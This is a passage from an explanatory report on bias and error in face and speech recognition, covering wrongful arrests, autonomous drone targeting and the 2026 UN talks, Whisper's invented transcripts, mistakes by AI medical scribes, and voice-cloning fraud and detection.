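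The best algorithms have improved more slowly since then because they already make few errors. In mid-2024, NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of people at a fixed false alarm rate, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced top results in NIST's latest database search test. A supplier's press release is weak evidence of which company is best, but it is safe to conclude that several companies now sell software that misses no more than about two people in a thousand when the photographs are good.

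Police often don't have good photographs. The 2019 edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* covered webcam pictures, profile views and casual photographs as well as mugshots. For at least 5% of images, true matches scored no better than false ones, so a person would have to decide which were correct. Pictures from a shop's ceiling camera are more likely to have this problem than passport photographs.

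### Unequal errors

A program that is accurate on average can also be wrong much more often about some groups of people. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

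Guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying them, so the test did not measure police software. It did show that companies had sold products without noticing a large gap in accuracy between groups. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, they found that companies could narrow the gap. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group.

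In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Women, children and the elderly also had more false matches than average. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed very small differences between groups, and several developed in China did not have the problem with East Asian faces. The usual explanation is that each company trained on the faces most available to it, which fits the view that more varied training data reduces failures.

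Better accuracy can help even if it leaves the ratio between two groups' false match rates unchanged. Suppose a system falsely matches one pair in 10 million in one group and one in 100,000 in another. Searching a million faces from the same group would then produce an average of 0.1 false matches for the first group and 10 for the second. If both rates fell by a factor of a thousand, the second group's average would drop to 0.01, still a hundred times the first group's.

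Accuracy is only part of the problem, because a police force may not choose the stricter setting even when it is available and fairer. The National Physical Laboratory also tested the software that British police use to search a national database, and published its results in December 2025. At one setting, searches gave false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people (9.9% for Black women). The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then lowered it again because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

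### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026 the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, which calls such errors "as much human as machine". The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents some of the victims, lists 15 known cases in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Both counts are minimums, since people may never learn that software picked them out. Nobody knows how often police searches lead to wrongful arrests, because there is no reliable total of searches.

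Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, was arrested after a face search linked him to an attempt to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Police had searched using grainy surveillance pictures. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up, and the two identifications were enough for a warrant. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that a search of number-plate scans had found no trace of his car near the scene. Dillon's complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), accuses police of letting software "stand in for an investigation".

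The line-up was the worst part of this procedure because it seemed to be a second piece of evidence. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who remembered that man was likely to choose Dillon too. A bigger database makes this worse because it will usually contain a closer lookalike.

Other cases went wrong in similar ways. Kimberlee Williams was at home in Oklahoma for Christmas when someone committed bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited, according to *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* by INCLO, a network of civil-liberties groups. She was arrested and lost her job as a result, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent about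 six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

Unequal errors also seem to matter here. In 2024, Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, counted seven known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, and nearly all the people arrested were Black. But seven cases are few, and police may search for Black suspects more often, so we can't tell from this count how much of the disparity comes from the software's errors and how much from the choices of the people using it.

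Most of these arrests would probably not have happened if detectives had checked an alibi first. After its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement to stop making arrests based on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up. Such rules are inexpensive and work with any algorithm, but officers have to follow them. In Florence, Kentucky, police policy allegedly treated matches only as leads, but a detective still relied on one to have Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

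### When the match is correct

Face recognition is easiest to justify at border gates. A passport gate compares one traveller with one photograph, so the chance of a false match doesn't grow with the size of a database, and the traveller stands still and faces the camera. People aren't very good at this task. When David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in 2014, they accepted a photograph of somebody else 14% of the time.

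Police argue that live cameras find dangerous people whom officers would miss, and that a strict threshold makes mistakes rare. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. The alerts led to 962 arrests. The force almost immediately deletes the data of people who don't match.

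Eight of the 10 false alerts were for Black people. If 40% of the people scanned had been Black, an unbiased system would produce eight or more false alerts for Black people out of 10 only about 1% of the time. Nobody recorded the ethnicity of everyone who walked past, so this is a reason to investigate further, not proof of bias. Still, ten errors in 3 million is a very good result, and a critic concerned only with errors would have little to object to.

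Some critics object to face recognition even when it identifies people correctly. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey online, apparently used face recognition to identify him, and arrested him on the underground a few days later. As far as anyone knows, the identification was correct. A court fined him for demonstrating without giving notice. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

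A larger-scale example comes from the Chinese city of Sanmenxia, where police used cameras to check whether passers-by were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, 500,000 times in one month, according to a 2019 New York Times report. Errors would have been bad for the people misclassified, but a perfect classifier would have made it easier to persecute Uyghurs.

Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who favour a complete ban, have argued since 2018 that face recognition differs from older kinds of surveillance, and better accuracy strengthens each step of their argument. People can't leave their faces at home, as they can their phones. Following one person used to take a team of officers, so police had to choose whom to follow. With a good recogniser and the cameras already in the street, police can follow everyone with little more effort than following one person. People who know this may stay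 away from a protest or a clinic.

Police reply that the law can limit whom they search for, as it limits wiretaps. This is a reasonable answer where courts are independent and police obey them. But the equipment outlasts the government that installed it, and changing the list of wanted people takes far less effort than building the system did.

The European Union's AI Act tries to write such limits down. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

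- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing this. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web or security cameras, which is how the American company Clearview AI built its own.

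The ban covers only live identification. It does not apply to comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo. For searches of recorded video, the Act sets weaker conditions, which did not yet apply in late 2026. Police who are barred from scanning a march live may therefore still be able to film it and search the recording later, so the ban would have done little to help Glukhin.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended them anyway, an offence punishable by a fine. Rights groups argued that this broke the Act, and the dispute did not depend on how often the software was wrong.

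### Drones that keep to a target

The AI Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use, where the same recognition techniques guide weapons. Soldiers in Ukraine fly small attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends, so the pilot may lose control in the last few hundred metres.

A drone that can recognise its target can steer towards it without a link to the pilot. The pilot first chooses a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone then finds the same vehicle in each new picture. Missiles have followed targets since the 1970s by tracking a patch of contrast, but a shadow or a puff of smoke could disturb the tracking. Learned features are more reliable because they change less when the target looks larger, turns or is partly hidden by a tree.

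The word "autonomous" covers very different degrees of human control:

| What the software does | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|
| Follows a vehicle that the pilot marked | The pilot |
| Points out possible targets on the screen | The pilot, from the software's suggestions |
| Searches an area and attacks what it recognises | The software |

There is good evidence from Ukraine for the first two. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar wrote that automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate comes from people who build and use the drones, and no published trial confirms it. In July 2025 Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 such guidance kits, enough for a small fraction of the millions of drones Ukraine makes each year. Both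 armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which resist jamming and keep the pilot in control throughout.

The evidence for the last row of the table is much weaker. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any of them had chosen a target alone, and the manufacturer denied that they worked that way. In 2023 a Ukrainian company told New Scientist that its drones had attacked without human oversight on a small scale, but nobody outside the company confirmed it. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. The agency's evidence was captured hardware, which can show what a drone might be able to do but not what happened in a particular attack.

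It is difficult to confirm independently that a weapon chose its own target, because a video of a strike looks the same whether a person or a program made the choice. Armies and companies keep secret the software and records that would show the difference. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate autonomy, and opponents have a reason to allege it. In November 2026, activists said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had reached conflict zones in a few instances but were not yet widely used (Keaten, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

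### Would an accurate weapon be acceptable?

Armed forces that want these weapons argue that a drone that hits the vehicle its pilot chose does less damage than a barrage of artillery shells, or than a drone that loses its link and crashes into a house. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or desire for revenge. Commanders add that enemy jamming of radio links will force them towards autonomy anyway. Since 2012, US policy has not banned autonomous weapons, but has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

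Such a weapon's accuracy depends heavily on where an army uses it. A recogniser might detect 90% of military vehicles and mistake 2% of civilian ones for military. In a town with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it would mark 9 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones as targets, so about two-thirds of its targets would be civilian. On a stretch of front that most civilians have left, with 900 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, it would mark 810 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones. An army also couldn't trust accuracy figures from peacetime tests for long, because the enemy would respond with decoys, camouflage or patterns designed to fool the recogniser.

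This supports part of the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Since 2021 it has asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to certain kinds of target, and to limit where and how long they operate, so that the people launching one can foresee what it will hit. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people.

Better recognition would not remove the last objection. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but a weapon that recognises uniforms perfectly would still identify them as soldiers. A better network might learn to recognise raised hands, but soldiers surrender in many ways, and no army can collect many recordings of them doing so. Commanders also have to judge whether an attack would harm civilians out of proportion to its military value, which depends on the wider battle as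 well as on what is in the picture.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil-society groups campaigning for a treaty, goes further. It thinks that letting a machine decide to kill a person is degrading, however rarely the machine chooses the wrong one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned for years about cheap weapons that can pick out a kind of person. Because these weapons need no pilots, a small group could launch thousands of them. A network that reliably recognised people by age, sex or ethnicity would make it easier to massacre people of a particular kind, so greater accuracy increases the danger, as it does with cameras in the street.

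### The UN talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules. On 4 September an expert group adopted its final report by consensus, finishing three years of work. According to a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group had agreed on elements for a future instrument but left open what kind of instrument it would be.

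The member countries met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to Nzuzi Esengo (2026), in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons.

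*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of the treaty, describes how the dispute came down to a few words on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to "negotiate" and to the inclusion of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

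The final text, agreed on 21 November, gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Swiss have a point, because states that had only discussed the subject for over a decade now have to draft a text. But any one of them can still block the result, and the two that resisted hardest are among the leading developers of such weapons.

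Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to negotiate elsewhere. They did this for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty, and since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty.

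## What speech systems mishear, invent and imitate

Speech programs share two problems with face recognition. They make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and one of their abilities, copying voices, can do more harm as it improves. They also sometimes transcribe sentences that nobody spoke. Developers have trained much larger models since researchers first measured these problems, so we can check whether better training has fixed them.

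### Misheard speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It matched the two groups' recordings by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the gap was large for all five systems. The recognisers made at least one error for every two words in 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

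The group then looked for the cause. The companies kept their language models secret, so the researchers tested public ones such as GPT-2, which predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. Next they compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in the same words, such as "and my mother was a". The recognisers still made about twice as many errors with the Black speakers, so the difference had to come from pronunciation and rhythm. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the companies had probably trained on too little audio from Black speakers, though they could not inspect the training data.

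One weakness of the study is that all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States. But the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests that dialect mattered more than region.

In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) avoided the regional problem by using only speakers from Washington State, who read words from a list. They tested four commercial systems in 2022 and found a smaller gap, but they had only four speakers per ethnic group. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine downloadable models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same prompts. All nine had a higher error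 rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group.

| Study and system | Kind of speech | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, average of five | Interviews | 35% | 19% |
| Scott and colleagues, average of four | Word lists | 20% | 15% |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 | Read prompts | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Read prompts | 8.5% | 2.8% |

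The studies used different kinds of speech, so the fall from 35% to 8.5% does not measure progress. The last two rows are comparable. Qwen3 made three times as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, while Whisper made nearly the same number with both groups. But Qwen3 still made fewer errors with Black speakers than Whisper did, so which system is "fairer" depends on whether the word means a smaller gap between groups or better transcripts for Black speakers.

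Other accents have not fared better. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. The gap between the standard accent and the worst-recognised one averaged 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the set, and shrank reliably over that period on only two of the eight. Sixteen systems are too few to rule out a slow improvement on the others. The systems also had different aims, and the largest setback, 65 points for speakers of the Ugandan language Nkore, came with a Meta model built to cover more than a thousand languages.

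*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines how two features of the dialect affect speech recognition, using about 10,000 utterances. Speakers may shorten the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", or leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Shortening a word mainly caused errors in that word, while leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to each feature did not consistently shrink.

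### Why a recogniser can invent a sentence

A speech recogniser from 2008 had to match every frame of sound to part of a phone or to silence. It often chose the wrong word, but usually one that sounded similar. Deep Speech had a comparable safeguard because it could output blanks during silence.

Whisper takes a conventional log-mel spectrogram as input but produces text differently. One network, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into lists of numbers. A second, the decoder, then writes the transcript one piece at a time. The probability of a transcript is

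P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the successive pieces of text. Every factor depends on both the sound and the text so far. When someone is speaking, the sound largely settles what comes next. Over silence it carries almost no information, so P(w₂ | w₁, audio) is close to P(w₂ | w₁), and the decoder behaves like a chatbot continuing its own text. Nothing in the formula ties a word to a particular moment in the recording. The text ends only when the decoder outputs an end marker.

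In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper service invents text when transcribing ordinary interviews. They ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023, about 40% of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The inventions usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers compared the two transcripts and checked the differences by hand. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". One transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added text about dipping sticks in egg wash.

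Transcripts of about 1.4% of the recordings contained invented text. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated a broadcaster or website. Invented text appeared for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses probably explain part of this difference, since on average 41% of a recording contained no voice when the speaker had aphasia, compared with 15% in the comparison group. Recordings with a larger share of silence were more likely to be transcribed with invented text, even after the researchers allowed for aphasia, age and other characteristics.

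By December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had done so before. Services from five other companies invented none in the same recordings. The comparison somewhat favors those services, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed, and the others might fail on different ones.

### Current rates and remedies

Downloadable versions of Whisper still often invent text when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that large-v3 wrote words for 62% of 42 silent clips, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that an earlier study got text for 40.3% of its non-speech inputs. Such rates depend heavily on the clips and on whether a lone full stop counts as text. They are also a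 poor guide to how often Whisper invents text in ordinary recordings, which mostly contain speech.

The simplest remedies for invented text don't change the model. A separate program can detect speech and pass on only the parts of the audio that contain it. Whisper also tends to invent the same phrases, such as "thank you for watching", and *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a filter that removes the most common ones. The filter can also remove real speech, because people sometimes do say "thank you for watching".

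*CrisperWhisper* (2024) restores some of the constraints of older recognisers. It modifies Whisper to give each word an accurate start and end time, and its developers delete any piece of text that lasts less than 50 milliseconds, too short for someone to have said it. On Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, the model produced no harmful inventions, although it repeated itself on 10 of them before the deletion step.

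Developers can also retrain the model on recordings whose correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli found that this worked but taught one model to keep quiet too often. His own version therefore also trained on synthetic speech containing the commonly invented phrases, so that the model had examples of when to write them and when not to:

| Version of Whisper | Wrote words over silence | Recovered phrases that were really spoken |
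|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| A Malaysian version trained with non-speech audio | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

This is good evidence that better training examples can fix much of the problem, but they didn't fix all of it. On a harder set of real recordings without voices, chosen because they had made a model fail, Zolkepli's version still wrote words for 47.8% of clips.

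### Errors in medical records

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and have a language model write the note. In a survey of 598 British general practitioners, reported by Medical Economics (2026), 40% were using one. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes errors found by Healthwatch England, which represents patients. The health service was using 27 of these products, and none was regulated as a medical device.

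Speech recognisers make many errors when transcribing medical consultations. *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study of nurses visiting patients at home, found a median word error rate of 39% for Amazon's general service and 84% for Whisper, although recognisers had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard's telephone calls years earlier. Amazon's service did worst on short remarks, partly because it assigned correctly recognised words to the wrong speaker. Its median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

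An automated scribe can make errors in the transcript or in the note it writes from it. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* separates the two by having a language model write 327 nursing notes from three kinds of transcript. On average, an automatic check classed 9.0% of the text as invented when the transcript came from an ordinary recogniser, 2.5% when it came from a recogniser trained further for the task, and 2.4% when it came from a human. Better speech recognition therefore removed nearly all the extra invented text, but the language model still invented some even when it worked from human transcripts.

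Clinicians who checked 12,999 sentences from notes by hand found a lower rate, 1.47%, of invented sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the clinicians judged 44% of these inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.9853³⁰) and about an 18% chance of containing a serious one. The original paper, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), lists an author from Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe.

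In a hospital trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported that the scribe software had invented content, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had mentioned.

NHS England expects a clinician to review each note before it enters the record, according to *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function*. Clinicians catch nonsense more easily than plausible mistakes. In dental dictation, for example, *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* found "upper right canine" written as "upper left canine", an error that could lead a dentist to pull the wrong tooth. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, therefore call for regular audits of scribes already in use,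 similar to the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale.

### Copying a voice from a few seconds of speech

Voice cloning grew partly out of programs that recognise speakers. Such a program turns each recording into a list of numbers, as FaceNet does with faces, and recordings of the same person get similar lists. In 2018 Ye Jia and colleagues at Google gave a speech generator one of these lists along with a text. The generator had learned from many speakers how the numbers relate to the sound of a voice, so it could read the text in roughly the voice of someone it hadn't been trained on.

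*Voxtral TTS* describes a more direct method. The learned codec turns a voice sample of 3 to 30 seconds into audio tokens, and the model receives these followed by the text to read. In training, the model learned to predict a recording of a text from the text and a voice sample, and copying the sample's pitch, accent and pace improved its predictions. For each frame of audio, the model first predicts the token that represents the words. A smaller network then refines random noise in eight steps into the other 36 tokens, which describe how the voice sounds.

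The model can imitate a new speaker without further training. At the codec's rate of about 2,140 bits a second, three seconds of speech take up roughly 800 bytes, or about 130 words of plain text. That is too little data to contain everything about a person's voice, so the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about other voices. This may be why a clone can sound right to strangers but wrong to a close relative.

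### Can people tell?

People are not good at spotting cloned voices, even in experiments where they know that some voices are artificial. In 2023, Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played recordings to 529 people, who identified 73% of the artificial ones. Practice helped only slightly. In 2025, Sarah Barrington and colleagues at Berkeley tested clones made with a commercial service. Listeners recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time, and about 80% of the time they thought that a clone and a real recording came from the same person. The same year, Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that people judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real voices. People would probably do worse on an unexpected call over a poor line from someone who sounds like a frightened grandchild.

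Criminals have used cloned voices, but the scale is uncertain. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with imitations of senior colleagues. The same year, the US Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million over calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That total covers every kind of impersonation, including emails and ordinary phone calls, so it is only an upper limit on the reported losses from cloned voices.

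### Can machines tell?

Some banks use a caller's voice as a password. Their software converts the voice into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored one. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get into his account at the British bank Lloyds. That year Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published a method that removes traces of artificial speech from a cloned voice. It fooled some verification systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. It fooled Amazon's call-centre system 10% of the time with a single four-second attack and more than 40% of the time within 30 seconds.

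A more accurate speaker recogniser may not help much, because developers of voice clones can also use it to train better clones. *Voxtral TTS* reports that the final stage of training was partly designed to increase the measured similarity between the copy and the original speaker. A stricter threshold would reject some clones, but it would also reject more genuine customers, such as those whose voices are altered by a cold. It could also affect some groups more than others. In *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics*, a 2022 study, programs identified white speakers correctly 78% of the time, Black speakers 66% and Asian speakers 61%.

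Companies therefore add detectors, networks trained to tell real speech from artificial speech. These do well on the generators they were trained on and much worse on others. In 2022 Nicolas Müller and colleagues collected real and fake recordings of politicians and celebrities from the web and found that some detectors' error rates rose as much as tenfold. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. The detectors' score for ranking fake audio above real audio was 48% lower than on older tests, where a 50% drop from a perfect score would mean guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors trained on the new fakes did better.

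The detectors seem to have learned shortcuts, such as a faint buzz typical of one generator, which the next generator may not produce. Developers also train speech systems against detectors. The Voxtral codec was trained alongside eight networks that learned to distinguish its output from real recordings, and training made its output produce internal features in those networks similar to the ones real speech produces.

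Detecting cloned voices is even harder when few calls use them. Suppose one call in 10,000 to a bank uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 90% of clones but wrongly flags 1% of real callers. Out of a million calls, it would flag 90 clones and about 10,000 real callers.

### Passing defects or costs of the method?

Metzger and colleagues write that developers often treat unequal error rates as a temporary fault that larger models will correct. Zolkepli takes a similar view of invented text, but he expects the right examples to fix it, rather than larger models. He says that Whisper "just does not know how to say nothing" and calls the defect "narrow".

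The evidence on inventions mostly supports him. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out parts of recordings, Whisper added 38 times as many words as recognisers built around large language models did, which suggests that a stronger language model does not make invention unavoidable. But a larger model does not always invent less. On Indian-accented speech, the large version of Whisper added 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, often by repeating a phrase, while the medium version added 1.5.

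Developers can also pass the defect on without noticing. Many train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the invented text. Zolkepli notes that the new model then gets no examples of silence paired with an empty transcript, so it has no chance to learn to leave silence blank.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues recommended training speech systems on more recordings of the speakers they mishear. That may not be enough, because Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which training data balanced between dialects still produced unequal error rates. But developers have hardly tried to close the gap in error rates between groups of speakers. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 tests of English in the technical reports on the 16 systems they studied, and only 12 took any account of accents. A company that doesn't measure the gap can widen it with its next model without noticing,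 so the gap's persistence is weak evidence that learning from data can't close it.

Unlike mishearing and invention, voice cloning is something developers intend, so more data and better training will make clones more convincing. Detectors have to be updated for each new generator. Companies that sell cloning can require proof of the speaker's consent, but criminals can use free programs that don't require it. The most dependable defences don't involve judging the voice. A bank can call the customer back on a number it already has, and a family can agree on a secret word.
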